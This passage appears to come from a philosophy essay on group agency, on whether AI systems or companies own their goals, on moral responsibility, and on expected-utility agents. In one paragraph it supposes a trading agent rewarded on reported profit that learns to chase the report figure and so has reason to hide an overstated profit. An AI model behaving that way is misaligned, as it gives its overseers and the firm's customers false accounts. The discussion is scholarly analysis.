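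In his 2003 paper, Pettit argues that groups with purposes have to impose the discipline of reason on the group as a whole, not only on each member. This need can arise even without a formal list of premises. Suppose three partners run the trading firm by majority vote. In March they decide to hold total spending steady, in April they decide to hire researchers, and in May most of them want to leave every other budget alone. Each partner may be consistent. One would pay for the researchers by cutting something else, another would hire nobody, and the third would let spending rise. Yet the firm can't do all three things the majorities favor. If it stands by its March and April decisions, it must make cuts in May that most partners oppose.

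The firm doesn't have to overrule the partners, because it could reverse one of its earlier decisions instead. But if it did this every time, its staff and its bank couldn't rely on its decisions.

Townsend's main objection concerns how a group becomes an agent. Pettit holds that group agents are made and not born, and Townsend asks who makes them. If the group itself decides to start reasoning as a unit, it seems it must already be an agent. Pettit appeals to joint intention. Each member intends that they pursue a purpose together and intends to do her part. She does so because she believes that the others intend the same, and all of them are aware of this. These are attitudes of individuals, so they don't presuppose a group agent.

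Townsend grants that joint intention may explain why members want the group's views to be consistent, but he doubts that it explains how the collection of people can respond by adopting a procedure. He tentatively suggests that a group becomes a person partly because outsiders recognise it as one.

This objection seems weaker for groups that are formally founded. A legislature can write a court's rules before any judge sits on it, and the founders of a company can each sign its articles as individuals. The objection is harder to answer for a group that gradually starts reasoning collectively without anyone setting the rules.

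### Fictions and spokesmen

Some philosophers deny that groups are really agents. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) defends what he calls a strong realist position against three forms of this denial.

On one sceptical view, talk of what a group believes is metaphorical. Velasquez's "as-if" view of corporate intentions is close to this. The discursive dilemma makes the metaphor harder to translate, because "the court thinks he is liable" can't just mean that most judges think he is. A sceptic could say that it refers to the output of a procedure. But that output leads the court to order payment and limits what the court can consistently hold about related questions, which is much of what we expect of a belief.

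Others claim that a theory of society doesn't need group agents. List and Pettit argue that someone who tries to predict what groups will do by tracking only individuals will "fail to see the wood for the trees". The sceptic can reply that we may need group agents in practice but not in principle. She would then have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't show that we can do without people, since a detailed enough account of their cells might also predict their behaviour.

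On a third view, which Pettit associates with treating groups as "pragmatic" fictions, a group's agency belongs to some individual or set of individuals. This fits groups that have an authorised spokesman. Townsend traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a group becomes an agent when its members authorise some person or body to speak and act for all of them. If the trading firm's founder makes every decision, then "the firm expects oil to fall" only means that the founder expects it to fall, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of group minds.

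Pettit agrees that a group wouldn't be an agent distinct from its members if its spokesman could speak for it just by consulting her own opinions. He calls this a redundant realism, because everything we learn by recognising such an agent can be put in terms of individuals. His own theory is for groups whose spokesman can't just consult her own opinions. Judge 2, for instance, might read out a verdict that she and most of the court reject.

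Pettit (2023) treats authorising a voice and constructing a voice as separate elements of group agency. The other three elements he lists are flexible pursuit of purposes, acquiescence by individuals, and a capacity for commitment. Appointing a spokesman authorises a voice, but when the members disagree, a person or procedure still has to construct what the spokesman will say.

### Whether votes add up to a belief

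Kang's own objection concerns how members' attitudes become a group's attitude. List and Pettit use aggregation functions, rules that take all the members' attitudes and return the group's. Under majority voting, for example, the group believes P if and only if most members do. Kang instead interprets "the group believes P" to mean that all its members come to accept P, even if some do so grudgingly.

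In many cases, some members don't go along with the function's result, as when people protest the result of a vote. The function then assigns the group a belief it doesn't have. When all the members do go along, Kang thinks the best explanation is a shared commitment to accept the result, because a mere disposition to go along wouldn't entitle anyone to blame a member who refused. But then the outcome is only a common attitude, one that every member holds and knows the others hold. List himself distinguished common attitudes from corporate attitudes, which belong to the group as an agent. Kang concludes that List and Pettit's functions never produce the corporate attitudes their theory needs.

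List and Pettit's reply to another critic, Kurt Sylvan, also applies here. Sylvan argued that a group's beliefs reduce to neat patterns of acceptance among its members. List and Pettit replied that groups can form beliefs in various ways, and that members accept a belief after the group has formed it, so their acceptance can't have produced it.

Kang's interpretation of "the group believes P" seems to be the weak point. Judge 2 can go on believing there was no breach and write a dissent, and the court will still have held the defendant liable. The court needs her to go along with the ruling, which is closer to the acquiescence on Pettit's list than to belief.

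Kang could answer that "acceptance" was always meant to include grudging acquiescence, and that this shared acquiescence is all there is. But that wouldn't mean there is no group agent. Someone could describe a brain cell by cell without mentioning a thinker, and nobody would conclude that the brain's owner doesn't think.

The objection does show that an aggregation function alone doesn't make an agent. The television station could take a pair of its viewers' majority preferences as premises and derive the rest. The resulting preferences would be consistent, but the viewers would be no more of an agent than before, because they have no common purpose and nobody acts on those preferences for them.

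### Groups that sustain themselves

List and Pettit look at how a group forms its views, while Lewis-Martin looks at how it keeps itself going. He doesn't require an agent to have beliefs, since a plant pursues its own survival without any.

On his account, an agent's processes must sustain one another in a loop, so that A sustains B, B sustains C and C sustains A. He calls this operational closure, and the roots, stem and leaves of a plant have it. The system must also run down if one of these processes stops, a condition he calls precariousness. This rules out a crystal, which persists without doing anything once formed.

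The loop also shows where the agent ends. A plant needs the sun but does nothing to sustain it, so the sun is part of the plant's environment. Lewis-Martin argues that property law plays a similar role for corporations as the sun does for plants.

Lewis-Martin's example of a group that fails the test is John and Jane, a couple who agree to paint their house. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela counts them as a group agent because they and others take them to be one. Lewis-Martin disagrees, since Jane can keep painting if John hurts his arm. If they start a house-painting company in which John finds the customers and Jane does the painting, each job depends on the other, and the company may be an agent. The company could later replace both of them. But if John leaves and Jane does everything herself, the group agent disappears.

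Lewis-Martin also considers some people on a beach who form a human chain so that one of them can throw a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer. List and Pettit deny that the chain is an agent because it has no single system of belief and desire that could be used to predict its later actions. Lewis-Martin counts it as an agent because each person's grip depends on the others, and he thinks it doesn't matter that the group will break up within minutes.

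He doesn't discuss courts, and the verdicts on the court and the crowd below come from applying each theory to them.

| Group | List and Pettit | Lewis-Martin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A court that decides by premises | Agent | Doubtful, since others appoint and pay the judges |
| A company | Agent, if it forms consistent views and acts on them | Agent, if its processes sustain one another |
| A crowd running for shelter | Not an agent | Not an agent |
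| A couple painting their house | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| A rescue chain | Not an agent | Agent |
| A university | Agent | Agent |

The court is a doubtful case of a self-maintaining system because its work doesn't produce its own judges or budget. One could treat the government's money as part of the court's environment, like sunlight for a plant. It is harder to treat the appointment of judges that way, because judges are parts of the court, and a plant grows its own leaves. Perhaps the state is the self-maintaining system, and the court is one of its organs.

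In a crowd running from the rain, each person would run just the same if alone. A stampede is a less clear case, since everyone keeps running because the others do, which looks like a loop of mutually sustaining processes. Lewis-Martin could still exclude it, because he also requires an agent to act according to goals or norms, and a stampede has no obvious goal of its own.

His test is harder to apply than the diagram of A, B and C suggests. He says that a business needs its customers but that they are not part of it, while he includes students among the people whose activities sustain a university. Yet both are part of a loop. Advertising brings in customers, whose money pays for more advertising, much as teaching attracts students, whose enrolment supports more teaching. The loop alone doesn't explain why students belong to the agent and customers don't.

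The rescue chain is also a difficult case, because its members depend on one another but the chain doesn't recruit anyone or replace a person who tires. If mutual dependence is enough to make a group an agent, then two people are a group agent while they carry a heavy sofa downstairs.

The two theories also describe different properties. A government might convene a panel of experts for a month, pay all its costs and tell it to decide by premises. The panel would be independent of its members but wouldn't maintain itself. A shop whose owner makes every decision might keep itself going for decades, hiring staff and paying its rent, without holding a view that wasn't the owner's. So showing that a company has one property doesn't show that it has the other.

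### Power, hardware and repairs

Lewis-Martin's test grew out of work on living cells. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, recounts how Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, to describe how a living system's processes make the components that keep those processes running and set the system apart from its surroundings. Varela later extended the idea to non-biological systems and called the general property autonomy.

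Self-production doesn't seem to be enough for agency. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another theorist in this tradition, also requires a system to adapt by regulating its behaviour to improve its situation when conditions worsen. A bacterium that moves towards higher concentrations of glucose is the usual example of a very simple system acting for its own good. A hurricane and a candle flame also hold together while exchanging energy with their surroundings, but hardly anyone would call them agents.

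A deployed AI model does very little to keep itself running. A utility supplies electricity to the data centre, and other companies make the chips. Technicians replace broken hardware, engineers restart crashed processes, and the company that offers the model pays for it all. The model's parameters are a stored file, which persists without doing anything, much as a crystal does. A running copy is precarious in the sense that it stops when the power fails, but its own activity doesn't keep the power on.

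The model indirectly helps to keep itself running, because customers pay for its answers and some of that money buys electricity. But the company charges the customers, signs the contract with the utility and decides when to replace the model with a newer one. The model is part of the company's self-maintenance roughly as a van is part of a courier firm's. An employee also depends on her firm for wages, but her body repairs itself and she can look for another job.

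An AI system would count as maintaining itself if its own activity secured what it needs. It wouldn't have to build its own power station, since animals take their food from the environment and companies buy their electricity. An AI system that earned fees, rented servers and paid technicians to fix them would come close to maintaining itself the way a company does.

Tomczyk gives a reason to doubt that even this would make it an agent. Enactivists require an agent to draw its own boundaries, but the designers of an artificial system always draw them for it. An agent's norms also have to come from its own organisation. A patient with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but she is not their agent, because they don't serve anything she values. Restarting after every crash keeps a program going, but the restarts may serve only its engineers' aims.

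The point about designers can't be decisive if companies are agents, because founders also set a company's boundaries and aims. Tomczyk can appeal to another difference. She accepts that a group can meet the conditions of agency without itself being alive, but she holds that it does so thanks to its living members. Lewis-Martin is neutral about what a group agent's parts are made of. He points out that corporations already consist partly of machines and software, and he thinks a group agent might have no human members.

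Lewis-Martin and Tomczyk might therefore disagree about the trading firm if it replaced all forty employees with AI agents and still earned its rent and ordered its repairs. By Lewis-Martin's test, it could still be a group agent. By Tomczyk's reasoning, it would have lost the living parts that made it one, unless some other process served the same function. She allows for that possibility, but her standard is much higher than a system paying for its own servers. She suggests that an artificial autonomous system would be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism, though not biologically alive.

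### Macroagents

In 2026 a writer on AI alignment proposed the term "macroagent" for any process that optimises for something and has agents among its parts. The term covers teams, companies, countries and groups of AI agents. We describe a macroagent by its shared memory, its mechanisms and the agents among its parts. Shared memory is the information that many of the parts have because they belong to the macroagent. Mechanisms are the rules and structures that govern how the parts interact, including informal ones such as cultural expectations.

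The court's memory includes the case file and earlier rulings, its mechanisms include the voting procedure, and its agentic parts are the judges. If the same judges with the same opinions vote on the conclusion instead of the premises, the defendant wins. The court's independence from its members therefore comes from the voting procedure, and changing that procedure can remove the independence without changing any judge's mind. The same description fits the pair of AI agents in *AgentFlow*, where the rule about approving emails is a mechanism.

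The category includes much more than group agents. It includes the market, whose memory consists of prices, contracts and ownership records, and whose mechanisms enforce them. The proposal treats the market as a process that optimises for producing what people will pay for, though no one in it has to aim at that.

It applies the idea of independence to goals as well as views. A macroagent may optimise for something other than a weighted sum of its members' values. A company may pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of its employees have, because its mechanisms reward some choices and not others. Similarly, researchers may mostly run new experiments even if they all think someone should replicate the old ones.

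The proposal's author nevertheless holds that macroagents are usually agentic systems, not agents. Most of the agency in today's human organisations and AI teams comes from their members rather than from the memory and mechanisms that connect them. An ant colony is near the other extreme, since a single ant can do little. The author allows that a macroagent with extremely high internal coherence might be an agent, and that there may be no sharp boundary between the two.

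Part of the disagreement with List and Pettit is over words, because the author leaves "agent" undefined and prefers to keep it for typical cases such as humans and AIs. List and Pettit can agree that the judges do all of a court's thinking and still call the court an agent, because it forms consistent views and acts on them. They would also not call a company an agent if its departments constantly worked against one another. The remaining dispute is about companies that keep their decisions consistent but rely on their staff for nearly all the intelligence involved.

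## Whether machines and groups can have goals of their own

Neither a company's independence from its members nor an AI agent's operational autonomy makes its goals its own. A company can hold views that none of its staff share and still pursue an aim that its founders picked decades ago. An AI agent can work alone for two days on a task that took somebody less than a minute to type. Philosophers developed their accounts of owning a goal with human beings in mind. They disagree about whether being able to examine and revise a goal is enough, or whether how one came to have it also matters.

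### Endorsing and changing one's desires

A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she didn't want cigarettes, she has a second-order desire, which is a desire about her desires. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, quote Dworkin's later definition of autonomy as a person's capacity to reflect critically on her desires and then either identify with them or change them in light of her higher-order values.

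The later definition is less demanding. A baker who has never questioned her trade can be autonomous as long as she could question it and leave.

Endorsement alone can't be enough, since a hypnotist could plant a desire and also make his subject endorse it. Dworkin therefore also requires that the process by which a person comes to identify with her desires not be alien to her, a condition that Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, calls procedural independence. Hypnosis doesn't meet this condition, but a teacher's use of argument to change a student's mind presumably does.

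Accounts of this sort face a well-known regress objection. If a desire is mine because one of my higher values endorses it, something has to make that value mine, and a further endorsement only raises the same question. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses. Structural accounts, such as Harry Frankfurt's, depend on how a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural accounts, including Dworkin's and Alfred Mele's, depend on the process behind them.

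The trading firm fits Dworkin's definition fairly well if its board regularly asks whether the firm should be trading oil at all and can act on the answer. The firm's trading agent could write a competent essay against pursuing profit, but if it then goes on buying shares just as before, it hasn't revised its goal.

### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known example, from a 1995 book, is about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. He tells neither woman. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and when she reflects critically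 on her new life, she approves of it just as Ann would.

Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they are alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

Philosophers call this a soft-line reply, as Gudmunsen (2023) explains in *Artificial Moral Agency*. The hard-line reply is that Beth is autonomous, even though the dean has wronged her terribly. This reply gains some support if we imagine Beth twenty years later, when she has twice turned down early retirement and has defended her way of life to a generation of sceptical students. It would be odd to tell her that her love of philosophy still isn't hers. Our first reaction to the story may also be largely a reaction to the destruction of her old values. That destruction would explain why we think the dean wronged her, but it wouldn't show that she lacks autonomy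 now.

In Mele's own theory, a value is unsheddable if a person can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it by any steps she could bring herself to take. If she didn't arrange to be in this position, the value is compelled and she doesn't possess it authentically. If Ann had deliberately trained herself until she could no longer stop caring about philosophy, her devotion would be as hard to shed as Beth's, but it would still be authentic because she arranged it. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. He counts those values as compelled too, even though the agent had no earlier values for the devil to destroy.

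### Why a robot's goals might never be its own

A robot fresh from the factory is in much the same position as the devil's creature, and this is the basis of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. Most arguments against robot responsibility pick a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant them all of these capacities, including consciousness and critical reflection on values. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

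1. A robot needs some built-in goal, because otherwise it has no motivation to do anything, including to learn.
2. The robot cannot shed that goal.
3. Others installed the goal, and the robot did not arrange for them to do so.
4. A goal that one cannot shed and did not arrange to have is compelled, and so is not authentically one's own.
5. The robot's basic goal is therefore not its own, which undermines the robot's responsibility for actions rooted in it.

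Their example of a built-in goal is the reward function in reinforcement learning. They think it makes no difference that a robot that learns may surprise its designers, because the reward guided everything it learned. They present the argument as an explanation of why people doubt that robots are responsible, and don't claim to have settled the matter. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019), they argue more firmly that products of engineering cannot have the relevant kind of autonomy.

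The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Even if a robot needs a goal to get started, it doesn't have to keep that goal forever. A student might take up law to please her father, discover that she enjoys arguing in court, and carry on for that reason after he dies. She always has a motive, but it changes. A robot could in principle replace its goals in the same way.

Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that a robot evaluates every change by its existing reward, so it will abandon that reward only if doing so scores well under it. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, similarly argues that a machine that modifies itself evaluates its design by standards that came from that design, and he calls the result an infinite regress of manipulation.

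But people also have to start from values they already have. Hakli and Mäkelä's own example is a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uneasy about the killing, goes through a crisis and ends up as a peace activist. His unease must have come from his nature or his past, neither of which he chose. He seems to have been able to reject his father's values because he had more than one source of motivation, so one part of his character could conflict with another. A robot motivated only by a single reward would lack this capacity, but a system trained on the writings of millions of people who disagree with one another might have it.

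### Genes and upbringing

One objection is that human beings don't choose the genes and upbringing that shape them either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that being determined by outside factors doesn't remove autonomy, but being manipulated does. They consider engineering a robot's values closer to brainwashing Beth than to raising a child.

This reply fits badly with their view, following Mele, that the source of compulsion doesn't have to be an agent. If it doesn't, natural selection can compel too. Most people didn't arrange to fear pain or to love their children, and many of them couldn't stop by any step they could bring themselves to take. If these motives are compelled, a great deal of ordinary human conduct isn't autonomous, including that of a father who sits up all night with a sick daughter.

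One response is that only a designer's influence undermines autonomy. Gudmunsen defines design as an agent's intentional making or altering of a physical thing so that it has a function. Evolution has no intentions, so it didn't design us in this sense. He also requires the function to explain a good part of what the thing does. Someone who edits one gene in an embryo to protect it against cancer hasn't designed the resulting person, because resistance to cancer explains very little of her behaviour. Dogs are a borderline case, because breeders shaped so much of their dogs' behaviour. Gudmunsen thinks that designed systems generally lack autonomy but that some kinds of design could produce an autonomous one. He thinks the most promising route is to let artificial organisms evolve.

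Drawing the line at intention creates a problem, though. Suppose two robots have the same goal and cannot give it up. An engineer chose it for the first robot, while in the second it emerged by accident in a simulated ecosystem. It is hard to see why the accident should make the second robot more autonomous. A goal's history may matter mostly because some histories, like Beth's, leave a person unable to escape what others have done to her.

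### Whether a trained model holds its training objective

The third premise, that others installed the goal, seems straightforward for a robot whose programmer wrote a reward function. For a language model, it is less clear that what the developers wrote is one of the model's goals.

During training, a language model predicts how a piece of text continues, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Developers usually train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. When someone later runs a copy of the model, the computer normally calculates no loss or reward, and the parameters don't change. The training objective is more like a school's marking scheme than a pupil's ambition. Some pupils who do well under the scheme come to love chemistry, while others only learn to guess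 what examiners like.

Dennett's intentional stance attributes to a system the goals that best predict what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä say that, from this stance, a reward function counts as one of the robot's attitudes, but the goals that best predict the robot's behaviour may differ from the reward function that shaped it. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but assuming that people want as many descendants as possible would lead to bad predictions about their use of contraception.

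In his 2025 paper on free will, List draws on Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2024 that a training process that only minimises loss could still produce internal states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. They regard whether AI systems have such states as a largely empirical question. Training might likewise produce states that work as goals, and those goals would not necessarily match the loss function.

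Suppose the trading agent's developers rewarded it for the profit shown in each evening's report. It may have learned to pursue profit, to pursue a high figure in the report, or only to follow habits that made money during training. In an ordinary week, all three would lead to similar trades, but the agent's behaviour would differ if a report overstated the profit. Unlike an agent pursuing profit, one pursuing a high figure would have a reason to hide the error.

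If the agent ended up with a goal that nobody chose, its developers caused that goal, but it is misleading to say they installed it. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument can still apply, because on Mele's theory a goal can be compelled even if nobody intended it. The argument then depends on whether the agent can shed the goal. A copy with fixed parameters can't alter them by changing its mind. A new instruction might redirect it within seconds, but then the person who wrote the instruction has changed the goal.

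### Groups and the people who run them

Hakli and Mäkelä reach the same conclusion about groups by a different argument, which Mäkelä first developed in 2007. People set up a group to serve a purpose they share, and this purpose becomes the core of the group's values. They also design the procedure the group uses to reflect and decide. A group can reach conclusions that most of its members reject, as the discursive dilemma shows, but Hakli and Mäkelä don't think this makes the group independent of them, because the members wanted a group that works like that. The group also acts only through the intentional acts of its members, who each control their own part. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that group agents are dependent and subordinate, and that it would be unfair to hold them morally responsible in their own right.

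They admit that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a robot can act without continuous human control once engineers have built it, while a group always remains under its members' control. So they need the argument from history for robots.

The claim about groups is convincing for three partners who run a small firm. In a large organisation, nobody may control the whole, even if each member controls her own part. A clerk at the trading firm can refuse to send a payment, but the firm can find another clerk, and its policy stays the same. Most of the staff didn't design the firm either, since they joined long after the founders had settled its purpose and procedures.

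The contrast between robots and groups also depends on who the group's members are. If the trading firm replaced all forty employees with AI agents, it could run without continuous human control, as a robot can. Its owners could still close it down, but a robot's owner can also switch it off. In their later paper, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a team of humans and machines cannot be a morally responsible agent, and that machines that aren't moral agents can't bear any of the responsibility.

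A company can usually rewrite its charter, so its goals look easier to give up than a robot's, but it isn't obvious that the company is then revising its own goals. Courtenage gives the example of directors who revise the articles of association, or adopt environmental goals, because of their own beliefs. (In many legal systems, shareholders must approve a change to the articles.) If four of the trading firm's seven directors come to care about the climate and vote to stop trading oil, they seem to have imposed their new values on the firm.

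The revision is more clearly the firm's own if it follows from commitments the firm already has. Suppose its charter requires it to leave any market where its trading misleads customers and it can't correct this. A majority of directors accepts that customers are being misled, and a different majority accepts that the firm can't correct it, but most directors would still rather stay in the market. If the firm leaves anyway, it has changed its aims for its own reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä would answer that people designed the procedure. That is true, but the founders who designed it may be dead, and each of us also learned how to reason from other people.

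Some organisations have much less room to change. Courtenage mentions a university whose donors have restricted its buildings to education. It couldn't turn to gold mining even if everyone who worked there wanted to.

### Reflexive autonomy and self-written code

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, directly compares people, institutions and machines. Her subject is moral agency, by which she means the capacity to have duties and deserve blame, whether or not the agent behaves well. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its conduct and reasons, and act on the result. She follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in keeping the threshold modest, since humans meet it with incomplete knowledge and unreliable rationality.

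Erskine thinks most states and companies pass this test too. They gather information, make decisions, and can look back at what they did and change their rules and culture. Machines fail because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy, which for a machine would mean being able to evaluate and revise the code and algorithms its programmers gave it, and to act on reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon system, can find, track and destroy a target without human help, but she calls this autonomy "in a very weak sense". Until a machine has reflexive autonomy, she says, its plans remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators. She takes no position on whether any machine could ever have it.

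A robot that could discard its original goals would also fall outside Hakli and Mäkelä's second premise, so the two accounts might agree about it.

AI agents already write some of the code that their developers use. At OpenAI, for instance, agents work on the software that serves models to users. An agent that rewrote the software it runs on to make it faster would still pursue the same goals, although it might seem to pass Erskine's test if the test is read literally. Courtenage considers a computer virus that rewrites its own code to get past anti-virus software. The virus's aim stays the same.

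You can learn little about a language model's goals from the code that runs it, because the model's dispositions depend mainly on its parameters. The same program can run two models with very different dispositions, and an agent could replace every line of that program and behave just as before. But if an agent keeps notes and rereads them before each task, one new sentence in the notes might change what it works towards while its code stays the same.

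Suppose a developer asks an agent to write the reward function for the company's next model. This task is much closer to setting values, but the values are another system's, and the agent is following an instruction. Similarly, a teacher who writes a syllabus may change what her pupils care about without reconsidering her own values.

To revise its own values, an agent would have to assess an aim it now acts on, find reason to give it up, and then act differently without being told to. A statement that it has changed its mind would be weak evidence, since a language model can produce that statement without having changed. Better evidence would be a lasting change in what the agent does when the old and new aims conflict, together with some understanding of the mechanism behind that change.

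Developers have good reason not to build such an agent. Courtenage points out that people make a machine to achieve their own goal, so its design has to assure them that it will. An agent that could decide against its goal would offer less assurance. The donors who restricted the university's buildings had the same worry about its future governors.

### Who is responsible

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, is more open to machine agency than Erskine or Hakli and Mäkelä. He thinks we can regard group agents as a special case of AI whose hardware is social rather than electronic. In his view, organisms, computers and organisations can all be agents because agency doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Anyone who accepts that a company can be responsible therefore can't rule out a responsible machine merely because it is artificial.

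List proposes three conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have access to the information those judgments require, and control its choice. A company can meet the first condition by setting up a compliance department or an ethics committee, so that outsiders can challenge its decisions on moral grounds and get an answer. In 2021 List thought no existing AI system met all three conditions, but he saw no barrier in principle to one doing so.

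Part of List's motive is to avoid responsibility gaps, in which the blame that individuals deserve falls short of the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap. A similar gap could open if an AI system caused a death even though its makers and operators had all been careful. List doesn't argue that a gap by itself makes the system responsible, since hurricanes also leave gaps and shouldn't be blamed for them.

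To the point that people design AI systems, List replies that designers are like parents, who shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Hakli and Mäkelä could object that parents don't give their children goals they can never abandon. List's 2025 paper suggests an answer, which is that nobody controls everything that formed their character, and if freedom required such control, no court could hold anyone responsible. For an agent to be free, he therefore requires only that it act on its goals and beliefs, have alternatives, and control its actions through its intentions.

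Beth is a problem for this answer, because after the brainwashing she seems to meet all three conditions. In 2021 List mentioned brainwashed people as possible examples of agents who lack the information to judge their choices, but Beth doesn't lack information about whether to spend Sunday in the office. He could accept the hard-line reply and say she is free. Otherwise he needs a further condition about an agent's history, and he would then have to show that AI systems can meet it.

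Courtenage holds companies responsible for their actions, but not machines. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what they want. If I secretly block all your options except ways of hurting a rival, you may still be responsible for choosing one, since you may have wanted to do it anyway. You are not responsible if I secretly implant the wish to hurt him. Courtenage argues that a machine's design works like the implanted wish. A company also has a design, but it doesn't determine the wills of the company's members. A machine's users and developers, unlike a company's members, are not parts of it. Courtenage thinks manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, so the company remains responsible.

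Hakli and Mäkelä think that having human members makes a company subordinate, while Courtenage thinks it makes the company free. Courtenage's view is hardest to apply when a company does what most of its directors oppose. He could say that the directors remain free to abolish the procedure that produced the decision. But if the company's freedom consists in the directors' freedom to overrule it, the company seems to have no responsibility beyond theirs. List's test avoids this problem because it requires only that the company as a whole can respond to moral reasons, however its members bring that about.

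Courtenage allows one exception for machines. If a machine's design were general enough, the design's influence might be too weak to excuse the machine. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it to make people happy and leave it to learn how. A broad aim alone would not qualify today's general-purpose AI models for this exception, because a developer can train a model simply to be "helpful" and still shape its responses in minute detail.

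Applied to the trading agent and the firm, the four positions give these verdicts:

| Position | Is the trading agent responsible? | Is the trading firm responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | No, since others gave it a goal it cannot shed | Not in its own right, since its members control it |
| Courtenage | No, unless its design is weak enough | Yes, if it is suitably organised |
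| Erskine | Not until it can evaluate and revise what guides it | Yes, if it can reflect on its conduct and change it |
| List | Only if it can make moral judgments and act on them | Only if it can make moral judgments and act on them |

Some philosophers reject machine responsibility for a different reason. Courtenage discusses Robert Sparrow's argument that we can't hold a machine responsible because it can't suffer punishment. Courtenage replies that a company doesn't experience punishment either, yet we fine and boycott companies.

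Lawmakers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or if human or corporate representatives take full responsibility. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if nobody was at fault. The trading firm would then pay for damage its agent caused, however careful its staff had been. This protects the firm's customers only if the firm has enough money or insurance to cover their losses.

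## Whether agents pursue one fixed goal

A board that votes to stop trading oil has changed what its firm pursues. Much of the theory of AI risk starts from an agent that would never do this. The fixed single-goal optimiser has one utility function, never changes it, and always picks the action with the highest expected value under it. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

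where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the agent gives to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $u(o)$ is the number that its utility function gives to that outcome.

Suppose the trading agent holds oil shares, and its utility is profit in thousands of dollars. Selling today brings a guaranteed profit of 50. Waiting until Friday brings a profit of 100 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 40 with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 60 − 16 = 44, and the agent sells. If good news raises the chance of the gain to 0.7, the expected utility of waiting rises to 70 − 12 = 58, and the agent waits. The news changes the agent's beliefs and behaviour but not its utility function.

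Utility doesn't have to be proportional to money. If a loss of 40 would bankrupt the firm, the utility function can give that outcome a very low number, and the agent will then be cautious.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit this formula. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and they used four axioms:

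| Axiom | What it requires | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Having no settled view on how much profit a cleaner conscience is worth |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of Z | Preferring oil to gas, but preferring a coin toss between gas and cash to one between oil and cash |
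| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a small enough chance of Z doesn't spoil X, and a small enough chance of X doesn't rescue Z | Refusing every gain that carries any risk of bankruptcy, however tiny |

They proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One can find this function by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the firm is indifferent between its present profits and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst, those profits have a utility of 0.8.

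The utility function is therefore a summary of preferences the agent already has, and the agent doesn't need to calculate anything. The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent may want, so an agent that wants only to be switched off at noon can satisfy every axiom. Because the axioms concern preferences at one time, an agent could satisfy them with one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday.

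The theorem also does not show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent that violates them will be worse off for it, so those claims need a separate argument.

### Why capable agents might come close

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk of the same name (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he gave the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. The program must decide which game to play each time it acts, so it needs a way to compare them. A utility function provides this by scoring both on one scale.

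The other main reason is exploitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that if an agent's choices fit no utility function, it must be giving up things it wants in some of those choices. For example, three directors on the trading firm's board are deciding whether to keep its spare capital in oil (A), gas (B) or bonds (C).

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
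| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

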